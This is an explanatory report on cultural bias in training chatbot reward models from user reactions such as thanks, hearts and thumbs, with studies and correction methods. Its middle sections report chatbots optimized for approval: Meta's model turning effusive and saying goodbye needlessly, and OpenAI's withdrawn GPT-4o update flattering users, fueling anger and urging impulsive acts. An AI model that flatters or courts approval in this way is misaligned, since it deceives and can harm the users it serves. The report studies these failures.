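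The lack of variety in chatbots' answers may be a bigger problem for satisfaction signals than for comparisons, since users usually see only one answer. A religious user who receives a secular condolence letter may thank the chatbot because the letter is competent, and the reward model will learn that secular letters please people. Nothing in the data would show that the user would have preferred a different letter.

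When a reward model is trained on how users express satisfaction, users replace the annotators, so the makeup of the annotator pool doesn't carry over. That could be an improvement, given how few people supplied some of the early datasets. But developers can set quotas when they recruit annotators, and they can't control which users express satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues asked every PRISM participant for six conversations, so a reserved person counted about as much as a talkative one. In chat logs, the preferences of the people who react most determine what everyone else gets, much as the 100 men's preferences did in the simulation. How much the others would lose depends on how different their preferences are from those of the people who react, and nobody has measured that difference.

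Before their conversations, PRISM participants also rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers, which is a reason not to treat one kind of preference as a stand-in for another. Spontaneous reactions could differ from both the ratings and the stated reasons.

The dialect audits vary the dialect of requests and answers, but not of users' reactions. Neither *Rejected Dialects* nor *The Dialect Tax* tests whether equally warm praise for the same answer would produce the same label in AAE and SAE, or what a reward model would learn if the labels differed.

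No study appears to have traced a cultural group's reactions through to a trained policy. A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found none, but it was a single query of one archive, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Companies may also have run this kind of analysis without publishing it.

Existing work studies user satisfaction signals and cultural differences separately. Han and colleagues trained a policy on heart reactions from real users, but aimed to please users in general rather than compare cultural groups. Agarwal and colleagues compared countries, but started from survey answers. They took responses from 100 people in each of 20 countries to questions about values, such as the importance of family and work. They used language models to turn these responses into about 500,000 examples, each with a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and then trained separate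 versions of a small model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

Training moved the models closer to the countries' values as measured by a different survey, reducing the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country than the comparison models' answers. They saw the requests on which the models differed most, so the difference in everyday use is probably smaller.

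This is good evidence that national differences in preference data can affect a policy. However, the language models wrote each pair of answers to contrast clearly in values, and every example had a label. Thanks and complaints would be a much weaker signal, because most users would give neither and many answers would be nearly alike.

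## What models learn when trained to win approval

Heart and thumb reactions are much sparser than the labels in these audits, but they can still change how a chatbot talks. Meta reported that its chatbot became more effusive after training on users' reactions, and OpenAI reported that its chatbot became more flattering. Neither account breaks its results down by country or language.

### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

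Han and colleagues chose hearts after checking which reactions predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Hearts had the strongest positive link, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one. The analysis controlled for several differences between users, such as how many requests they made on their first day. But it reports a single result for all users, so hearts could still be a much better sign of satisfaction in some countries than in others.

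Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often added one to end a conversation warmly. The reward model learned to predict hearts well, scoring an answer that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Its scores also closely tracked how the rate of hearts changed across ten versions of the chatbot (correlation 0.95). But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone or style.

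They also suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which new versions of the chatbot to release. A cultural bias in the score could then affect which version people get, even if no version was trained on the score.

Han and colleagues tested whether training on single answers works as well as training on comparisons. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the comparisons. This is limited evidence about hearts, because every label still came from a person who had compared two answers, which cancels out differences in how readily people react.

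The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each request, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score. The helpfulness, safety and heart models each scored answers to a separate set of requests. The heart model's set came from ordinary users, and only its score applied to those answers, apart from the usual penalty for drift. That may be why even a weight of 0.1 had visible effects.

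Finally, they randomly assigned users of Meta's product to one of the three versions. Each version received at least a million requests.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

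The 28% increase in hearts at the higher weight is convincing, though it amounts to only 280 more hearts per million answers. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

The helpfulness score fell by about 5% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Because that score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, the drop may mean that the chatbot became less useful, or that users like some things annotators don't.

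The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. When a user thanked it, the original version replied, "No worries, take care!" The version trained on hearts wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Answer length barely changed, because Han and colleagues had made sure that the heart model didn't much favor long answers.

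The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. In another example, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting.

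This is the closest anyone has come to showing the kind of bias this report covers. The policy learned to say goodbye, which doesn't make an answer better but comes when some people like to add a heart. It learned a habit of expression along with whatever it learned about satisfaction. Communities end conversations differently, so a chatbot trained this way might learn the farewells of the people who give hearts, though that is conjecture.

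Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They broke down their results only by type of use, so an overall increase could hide a decrease in some communities. For example, if a group that supplied 10% of the hearts gave 20% fewer while everyone else gave a third more, the total would still rise by 28%.

The live test was also too small to measure the effect in most individual countries. A country that sent 1% of the requests would have sent about 10,000 to each version. At average rates, its users would have given about 10 hearts to the original and 13 to the version with the higher weight, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% increase in one country, Meta would need about 230,000 requests per version from that country.

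### Earlier chatbots rewarded for cheerful replies

Cheerfulness had appeared in much weaker chatbots too. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded chatbots when users wrote positive messages, typed more or laughed. They measured laughter by counting "ha", which would miss the Spanish "jajaja" and the Brazilian "kkkk". All the chatbots trained on these reactions became more cheerful and supportive. They drew more of the rewarded reactions than the model they started from, but people didn't rate their quality any higher.

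The user reaction a chatbot is optimized for can greatly change what it says. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had Meta's BlenderBot chatbot write 20 candidate replies and used a model of users' reactions to pick one. When they picked the reply most likely to get any response at all, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. When they picked the one most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, the share fell to 8.5%, and crowdworkers preferred the results to BlenderBot's usual replies. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

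### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

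It's unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed to the problem. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have mattered. OpenAI didn't report a version that differed only in the thumbs reward. Meta's experiment is better causal evidence because its three versions were identical except for the weight on hearts.

Users' approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had found the model slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation with a similar account, in which the company overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after tests showed that users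 kept coming back. A small community has little influence on the results of a test like this.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that, with 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", no single default could suit everyone. The company said it was exploring more democratic ways to collect feedback, partly to reflect diverse cultural values.

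A few months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It didn't specify what had changed in training, but it said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People can return without saying thank you, so return rates should depend less on politeness norms than written praise does. But they depend on other things that vary between countries, such as whether people have a good alternative in their own language.

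Developers can reduce flattery once they look for it. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported OpenAI figures showing that flattering answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures are split by whether users pay, and they don't show whether the improvement was similar across languages.

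### How a rewarded style can spread

Rewarding a warm style only with users who like it may not keep a developer from imposing that group's taste on others. Even if the reward model can tell the groups apart, the policy may learn to use the style with everyone.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favored metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Answers in this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

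The habit also passed to a later model, GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI found many such mentions in the answers GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, and explains that reusing one model's answers to train the next can spread a verbal habit.

Warmth could spread between groups of users in the same way, but this case doesn't prove it would. The reward came from OpenAI's training setup rather than from users' reactions, and OpenAI mentions no reward at the time that discouraged goblins elsewhere. A group of users whose reactions favored restraint would train the model toward restraint, at least on that group's requests.

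### What is known about preferred tone by country

Whether a cheerful default causes a cultural problem depends on who dislikes it. Some people may find "Keep smiling!" friendly and others insincere. The proportions plausibly differ between communities, though direct evidence is scarce.

The best evidence comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own languages on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot.

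In the second study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each used one of four versions of the chatbot, which differed in surface design and sociability. The more humanlike design had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Sociability meant warmth, empathy, friendly follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

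Brazilian participants who got the humanlike versions were keener to use the AI again, wrote more, trusted it more and were more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who got the humanlike design without the added sociability were less keen to use the AI again and trusted it less than those who got the plainest version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues interpret this result as suggesting that humanlike cues may seem performative or manipulative to Japanese users, which is close to the idea of insincere cheerfulness.

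The national results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 effects, so about five would look significant by chance even if style made no difference. The design also combined emojis with a name and slower replies, and any of these could have put people off. The researchers report the negative reaction in Japan only for the version without added sociability, so it isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike warmth.

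The study didn't measure thanks, complaints or hearts, but its conversations are public, so other researchers could count these by country and compare the counts with participants' survey answers.

Other research is even less direct. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. People in the United Kingdom and the United States had the most favorable views and people in the Netherlands the least. The survey asked about a use of chatbots rather than their tone, and some of the gap could come from differences in how people answer on five-point scales. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) let participants tag a chatbot's messages during the conversation. Americans were less likely to tag the chatbot as "disrespectful" when it acted as a discussion partner than when it was more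 opinionated. Talking to the discussion partner increased empathy for other cultures only among the Americans, and the researchers suspect that its manner suited Latin Americans less well.

Older findings conflict on how Americans and Japanese people respond to human-likeness in machines. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites research in which Americans liked robots more when they looked more human and Japanese participants liked them less, but also a finding that human-likeness made Americans less comfortable and did not have this effect on Japanese participants. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), people in both countries imagined assistants that made small talk, joked and contradicted them. A developer who gave every Japanese user a reserved chatbot based on this evidence would mostly be acting on a stereotype.

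### A possible feedback loop

If a chatbot's tone puts off some communities, the damage could grow over time. Training on visible approval makes the tone warmer. People who dislike it use the chatbot less or stop reacting to it, so the next dataset contains fewer of their reactions, and the next reward model scores warmth even higher.

This loop is a hypothesis. Meta's experiment supports the first step. Evidence for the second comes mainly from what some Japanese participants reported about using an AI again, which doesn't show whether they would leave. No published study appears to have followed a community through the remaining steps.

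A calculation shows why a developer might not notice. Suppose groups A and B from the condolence letters keep their tastes and expression rates (14% and 2%). B starts with 80% of the users, the chatbot writes only effusive letters, and after each update a tenth of B's users leave while everyone in A stays.

| | At the start | After five updates |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of users | 20% | 30% |
| A's share of all thanks | 74% | 83% |
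| Satisfied users | 56% | 59% |
| Letters that get thanks | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Thanks increase by a third and average satisfaction rises because people who were less satisfied have left. Neither group likes the letters any more than before, but a developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that the updates were working.

The loop could slow or stop if users who dislike the tone complain instead of leaving, or if developers who track return rates separate the figures by country or language and see the losses. OpenAI quickly withdrew its GPT-4o update after many users objected, but a tone that bothered only one small community would produce far fewer objections.

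People can also change the tone themselves. According to Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, ChatGPT has had five settings for this since December 2025, but most people have never opened them. *Mind the Style* (2026) recommends this kind of control, partly because expectations of friendliness vary between cultures, though it didn't test that variation. If users who dislike the default switch to a plainer style and keep using ChatGPT, their reactions remain in the data.

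The loop wouldn't always favor warmth. If A had started with only 10% of the users, restrained letters would have earned more thanks overall, and the chatbot would have learned to write those. A's users, rather than the others, would then have had a reason to leave.

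## How to test for the bias and correct it

To find out whether thanks, complaints or hearts misrepresent how satisfied a group is, a developer needs a second measure that depends less on how people customarily express satisfaction. Chat logs can't provide one, so the developer has to ask people. The method has five steps: collect private ratings, compare them with people's reactions, check how the software labels those reactions, reword some of them in another dialect, and retrain the reward model with the groups weighted differently. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but apparently not together on a chatbot. Groups A and B are the invented groups from the condolence letter example, and the other worked examples are also invented.

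### Asking for private ratings

Suppose a developer recruits users from several groups and gives them the same tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula. The chatbot sends prepared answers, because people who write differently would otherwise get different answers. Participants reply however they like, or not at all. Afterward, on a separate page, they rate each answer from 1 to 5. The ratings come last because asking for them earlier might prompt people to say thank you.

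In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected satisfaction ratings alongside behavior on a live search engine. Users could rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale in a pop-up under the AI-written summary of the search results, while the software logged what they did. The data covers 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people. The ratings are useful because the same action can have opposite meanings. Someone who spends over 30 seconds on a linked page may have found the summary inadequate, or may have become curious to read more because of it.

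A pop-up has the same weakness as a heart because people choose whether to respond. The researchers also ran a laboratory study in which 31 people rated the summary after every search. This avoided the problem, but the study had fewer people and the searches were less like ordinary ones. For a cultural audit, paying a sample of people from each group to rate everything is probably better.

Ratings also depend on response style, meaning how a person uses the scale. King, Murray and colleagues proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Everyone rates short descriptions of invented people on the same scale they use for themselves. A vignette for a chatbot might read, "Ana asked for a formula. The first one gave an error, and the second one worked." Everyone reads about the same experience,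 so if two people rate Ana's satisfaction differently, they are presumably using the scale differently.

With two vignettes, one worse and one better, the simplest correction is

corrected rating = (own rating − worse vignette) / (better vignette − worse vignette)

Suppose one user rates the vignettes 3 and 9 out of 10 and the chatbot's answer 7. Another user, who moves every score halfway toward 5, rates the vignettes 4 and 7 and the answer 6. Both users place the answer two-thirds of the way from the lower vignette to the higher one, so both corrected ratings are 0.67.

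King and colleagues applied this kind of correction to a survey that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexican respondents had more. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of a man in a vignette who couldn't vote and believed that nobody in government cared about his problem.

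The method assumes that people judge themselves and the invented characters by the same standard. Politeness could violate this assumption if someone is frank about Ana's bad answer but kind about their own. The method also assumes that everyone understands the vignette in the same way, which has held up poorly in tests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) examined the World Health Organization's health vignettes in ten countries. If people in two countries understand the vignettes alike, they should see the same distance between a mild case and a severe one. The distances differed between countries in all eight areas of health, often by one to three standard deviations for pain. The first assumption held up better in vision and mobility, the two areas where the researchers could test it.

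People in some pairs of countries, such as Ghana and South Africa, understood the pain vignettes in nearly the same way. A developer should therefore check each pair of groups instead of trusting or rejecting vignettes in general. Different groups probably interpret concrete facts most consistently. "The formula gave an error twice" is safer than "the chatbot was friendly", because people may disagree about what counts as friendly. A neutral vignette about a condolence letter is harder to write.

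### Separating expression from satisfaction

The second step is to predict people's reactions from their ratings and their group. For thanks, a suitable model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃(R × G)

Here p is the chance that a user says thank you, R is the user's private rating minus the average rating, and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Wallin and Huang explain that the group term (b₂) tests for a bias that is the same at every level of satisfaction, and the interaction (b₃) tests for one that changes with satisfaction.

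If b₂ is negative, B's users say thank you less often than A's users who gave the same rating, which is a difference in expression rate. If b₃ is negative, B's rate of thanks rises less steeply with satisfaction, so each thank-you is weaker evidence about the answer. When b₃ isn't zero, b₂ describes the gap only at the average rating, so the developer should compare the predicted rates at each rating.

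With the expression rates from the condolence letters (14% for A and 2% for B), b₂ among satisfied users would be about −2.1, so B's odds of saying thank you would be about an eighth of A's.

Fitting the model twice, once with the satisfaction classifier's labels and once with labels from people in the user's group, helps identify the cause of the gap. If the gap disappears with the human labels, the classifier caused it; otherwise, the groups do express themselves differently.

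The table shows how much data a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| What differs | Rates in the two groups | Sample per group |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks from satisfied users | 14% and 2% | 80 satisfied conversations |
| Thanks from satisfied users | 10% and 5% | 435 satisfied conversations |
| Hearts on all messages | 0.10% and 0.08% | 350,000 messages |

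Detecting the sevenfold difference in thanks takes few conversations. If users are satisfied with 65% of answers, about 125 rated conversations per group would include 80 satisfied ones. This assumes that each conversation comes from a different person. If each person contributed five, with a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's reactions, the developer would need 2.2 times as many conversations.

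Heart reactions are much harder to study than thanks and complaints because people give them only once in a thousand messages, so a laboratory study will seldom observe one. Collecting 350,000 private ratings per group is impractical, and without ratings, a difference in how often groups give hearts could reflect a difference in their satisfaction rather than in how they express it.

Interactions also require more data. Suppose 5% of satisfied users complain in both groups, while 30% of A's dissatisfied users complain and only 15% of B's. Detecting the gap between 30% and 15% takes about 120 dissatisfied conversations per group, while detecting the interaction takes about 550 dissatisfied and 550 satisfied ones per group.

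Correcting a bias may take a far larger sample than detecting it. Among 80 satisfied conversations from group B, the developer would expect one or two thank-yous. If there were two, B's true expression rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 8.7%. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 satisfied conversations.

Random error in the ratings can make bias appear where there is none. Wallin and Huang point out that people with the same observed score don't necessarily have the same level of the underlying trait. Suppose 60% of the variation in ratings within each group reflects real satisfaction, and B's users are on average half a point less satisfied than A's. Among users who give the same rating, B's will still be 0.2 points less satisfied on average, and the model will wrongly attribute some of their dissatisfaction to reserve. Asking users several questions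 about each answer and combining their ratings would reduce this error.

### Checking how the software labels reactions

In the third step, people from each group label a sample of reactions without seeing the classifier's labels. The developer then compares across groups how often the classifier misses approval and how often it finds approval that isn't there, and does the same for complaints. Even if these error rates are equal, the groups may still be treated unequally.

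If the classifier recognizes 90% of one group's approving remarks and 80% of another's, the developer needs about 200 approving remarks from each group to detect the difference. At the rate that Shi and colleagues found in WildChat, people would have to read about 15,000 random messages per group to find that many. Reading a larger share of the messages that the classifier labeled as approving, and adjusting for this afterward, takes less work. The sample must still include plenty of messages that the classifier labeled neutral, because the approving remarks that it missed are among them.

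At least two people should label each remark, since native speakers disagree about sarcasm. The participants who gave private ratings could also explain what they meant in their replies.

Real remarks differ in content as well as dialect, so the fourth step changes only the wording. A speaker of both dialects rewrites each reaction from one dialect in the other, and the developer checks whether the label changes. Some labels will change in each direction by chance. If 10% of all labels become less favorable in the second dialect and 4% become more favorable, about 300 pairs are enough to detect the imbalance.

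Software could produce many more pairs. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues had language models rewrite chatbot answers to measure how much a quality such as sentiment affects a reward model's score. They treat these rewrites as imperfect, and imperfect rewrites are also a concern when testing dialects. In Mire and colleagues' audit, the apparent penalty against African American English largely disappeared when people had written both versions. One precaution is to have the software also rewrite the reaction in its original dialect, so that both versions contain any oddities it introduces.

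A label that stays the same can still be wrong, because the classifier may misread both versions. Neither step can detect the approval of people who write nothing.

### Following the bias into the reward model

In the fifth step, the developer trains a second reward model on the same data, weighted to give each group equal influence. Both models then rank the same pairs of answers, and the developer counts how many rankings differ between the two.

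Training involves chance, so even two reward models trained on identical data usually rank a few pairs differently. Suppose retraining without reweighting reverses 6% of rankings and retraining with it reverses 9%. About 1,200 pairs would be enough to tell these rates apart, but the developer should train several models of each kind because the number of reversals also varies between runs.

Reversals show that the weighting matters, but not that the new ranking is better. To find that out, the developer has to ask people in each group which answer they prefer. It also helps to check where the reversals occur. If the rankings of condolence letters reverse and those of spreadsheet formulas don't, the groups probably agree about formulas, and the developer can leave those rankings alone. If almost no rankings change, even a large difference in how the groups express satisfaction may be doing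 little harm.

### Adjusting the labels

One correction that needs no information about anyone's culture is to compare each person's feedback with their own past behavior. A thank-you from someone who rarely gives one would count for more than a thank-you from someone who ends every message that way.

Correcting for a person's rating habits works best when that person gives feedback often. In the Chinese-language conversations where people rated every answer, Wang and colleagues adjusted a language model's predictions to each person's habits in two ways, both of which need a record of past ratings. The first shifted the predictions so that their average matched the person's past average. The second kept the predictions in the same order but gave them the same spread of scores that the person had used before.

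Thanks and hearts are usually too rare to set a baseline for each user. If people give hearts to one message in a thousand, someone who receives 100 messages has a 90% chance of never giving one. In group B, where 2% of satisfied users say thank you, someone with 50 conversations has about a 52% chance of never saying it. The baseline for these people is zero. The method can also hide poor service, because someone who always gets bad answers will have a low baseline, and a slightly less bad answer will look like a success.

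Another option is to weight each thank-you by the inverse of the group's expression rate. A thank-you from group A would count as 1/0.14, or about 7, and one from group B as 1/0.02, or 50. The two condolence letters would then correctly tie at 65%. Weighting is mainly useful when the reward model can't recognize the group, because log-odds scoring removes most of the difference when it can.

Inverse weighting adds noise, because a few thank-yous from B now have a large effect on the result. If one letter satisfied five percentage points more users than the other, the developer could detect the difference with direct ratings from about 1,400 conversations per letter. Using thank-yous instead would require about 48,000 conversations per letter if the thanking rate were a uniform 8%, and roughly 110,000 if the rates were 14% and 2% and the developer applied inverse weights.

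Developers often cap large weights to reduce noise, but here a cap would bring back the bias. With a maximum weight of 20, the effusive letter would score 50% and the restrained one 41%. Errors in estimating the expression rate have a similar effect. If the developer estimated B's rate at 3% when it was actually 2%, the effusive letter would score five points higher than the restrained one.

### Learning from silent and noisy feedback

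Two recent methods try to correct for missing feedback during training. The first, Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM, is designed for silent users and trains two estimators together. One gives the chance y that the user liked the answer, and the other gives the chance t that a user who liked it would act on that.

If a user does nothing, the method doesn't simply record a dislike. It calculates the chance that the user liked the answer but stayed silent:

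q = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

If y is 0.8 and t is 0.1, then q is 0.78, so the method treats the silence as 78% of a like and 22% of a dislike. The penalty for the first estimator is

−[q log y + (1 − q) log(1 − y)]

for a silent user and −log y for one who reacted. The second estimator has a similar penalty, based on the chance that a silent user would have reacted to a better answer. Training alternates between recalculating these chances and adjusting both estimators.

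In Wang and colleagues' simulations, both parts of the method helped. On a dataset of safety ratings, the full method explained 79% of the variation in true ratings. This fell to 68% when the researchers ruled out silent likes and to 65% when they stopped the method from learning t. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model also did better on safety tests.

The proof that the method's preference loss is unbiased assumes that estimates such as q are correct. Feedback alone can't guarantee that, because the chance of a thank-you depends only on y multiplied by t. In the pooled example, the effusive letter receives thanks 6.1% of the time and the restrained one 4.3%. This could be because 61% of users like the effusive letter, 43% like the restrained one, and 10% of those who like either letter say so. It could also be because 65% like each letter, but 9.4% of those who like the effusive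 one say so, compared with 6.6% for the restrained one. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but only the second is correct. The formulas also treat y and t symmetrically, so swapping them would fit the data equally well. The experiments may have avoided this problem partly because they built on a model that people had already trained to score answers, though that is conjecture.

Another problem for cultural bias is that t doesn't depend on who the user is. Both t and y would have to vary by group. If only t did, the best-fitting model would still score the effusive letter about 1.4 times as high as the restrained one, because A supplies most of the thanks. The developer would also need private ratings to establish how satisfied each group is.

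Many of the same researchers developed the second method, *CausalRM*. Wang, Pan and colleagues address two problems with clicks, copies and upvotes. Some are mistakes, and people tend to react to answers they feel strongly about. Their loss function corrects for mistakes by modeling how errors arise. It also reweights each example using its propensity, the chance that it gets feedback. They report gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks.

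The standard way to correct for mistakes shows why a developer would need separate error rates for each group. It works backward from the software's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

true approval rate = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A noise-corrected loss applies the same idea to individual training examples. In the earlier example of misreading, the effusive letter scores about 57% and the restrained one 50%, though each satisfies 65% of users. With separate error rates for each group, the correction gives 65% for both. With the average error rates, it gives 70% and 60%, a wider gap than with no correction.

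Propensity weights have the same limitation. They usually divide each example's loss by its chance of getting feedback. CausalRM defines this as the chance that a user gives feedback on a given response, so it can vary by response but not by user. Suppose A's users leave a thumbs up or down 14% of the time and B's 2% of the time, whether they are satisfied or not. Averaged over users, each letter has an 8% chance of getting feedback, so both get the same weight and the bias remains. The effusive letter would get 76% thumbs up and the restrained one 54%. Weights based on each user's group would correct both figures to 65%.

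These methods are useful starting points that a developer could extend to include the user. But neither method's reported results include a test of whether it treats cultural groups equally.

### Learning from what users want

A correction such as "make it more formal" shows the developer what to change, however warmly or coldly the user phrases it. Corrections are also far more common than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, GPT-4o classified user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them the user tried again and gave feedback, while 1.25% were positive feedback.

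The researchers, most of them at Meta, used these corrections in a method called RLHI. A model rewrites its answer to follow the user's correction and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. In a test with simulated users who pointed out mistakes in math solutions, average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Stated reasons can also keep a reward model from learning to reward or penalize the wrong features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a method that uses people's explanations to decide which features of an agent's behavior should affect the score. If a user says a letter is too familiar, the reward model should be less likely to penalize its length or topic.

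Learning from corrections takes more computation than counting complaints, and it doesn't always work. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the content of feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. People who accept a bad answer without comment still provide no corrections to learn from. RLHI also discards a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. If that reward model favored warm letters, RLHI could discard the formal version the user asked for, though nobody appears to have tested this.

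RLHI's other version tailors the reward to the user. A language model summarizes each person's preferences from past conversations. The chatbot then writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and worst for training. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting chatbot won 77.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

This could help people with different tastes, because one letter would no longer have to suit everybody. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one, according to the summaries.

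Quiet users may benefit least, because the researchers kept only people with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback, which left many quiet people out of the training data. A chatbot might stereotype a new or quiet user by guessing their preferences from a name or a language. If a user's summary shows that they enjoy agreement, the reward model may also score agreement higher, which could encourage flattery. Limiting the summary to matters such as length and formality, and letting users edit it, would reduce both risks.

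### Asking a panel or checking the result

A developer can avoid much of the bias by asking a balanced panel to compare answers, as Community Alignment did in five countries. Comparisons cancel out differences in enthusiasm, and the developer can collect the same number from each person. The main drawback is cost. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, 5,000 from each of ten groups would cost at least $50,000. Panels also miss people who don't sign up for paid studies, and participants may care less about a letter written for a test than about one they have to send.

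A small panel can still be valuable alongside a large chat log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. People who like concise writing may choose a concise model and also rate it more favorably, so its average rating in the logs is misleading. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, a small experiment with randomly assigned models is enough to correct this if software can also rerun each model on the same requests. The log can make the estimates more precise, but a valid comparison doesn't require it. No single way of using the log was always best in their tests on summarization and coding.

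The result doesn't apply directly to thanks, because Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a log of thanks doesn't measure the same thing as a panel's ratings. A developer would have to use the panel to learn how well thanks predict ratings in each group. Randomly assigning answers wouldn't be enough by itself, because quiet users would still look dissatisfied if the experiment measured thanks. The proof also covers only single exchanges, and real conversations are often longer.

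For some tasks, the developer can check the result instead of relying on people's reactions, for example by testing whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right number. These checks could also help with the second step of the test. If they show that formulas work equally well for two groups, but one group says thank you much less often, worse formulas probably don't explain the difference.

Testing whether an answer works covers only part of what people want from a chatbot. A working formula can come with a confusing explanation, and there is no comparable test for a condolence letter. According to *LLM Post-Training* (2025), rewarding only the final result also makes it hard to tell which step of a long task deserves the credit. The survey warns that signals such as clicks and session length can reward engagement even when quality suffers. Developers who want to keep politeness norms from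 skewing the reward should therefore not simply replace thanks with time spent.

### Privacy and the choice of weights

Several of these corrections require knowing which group a user belongs to. Guessing someone's ethnicity or culture from their writing is intrusive, even if the purpose is to treat them fairly. Users may not want a company to store that guess, and the company could later use it for something else.

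The guesses are also unreliable enough to undermine the correction. Suppose software assigns 80% of people to the right group, and groups A and B are the same size. The measured expression rates would be 11.6% and 4.4% instead of 14% and 2%. After weighting by these rates, A would still have four times as much influence as B, down from seven times as much. The correction would also help least with the people who are hardest to identify, such as the Korean engineer who writes in English and would probably be counted as an English speaker.

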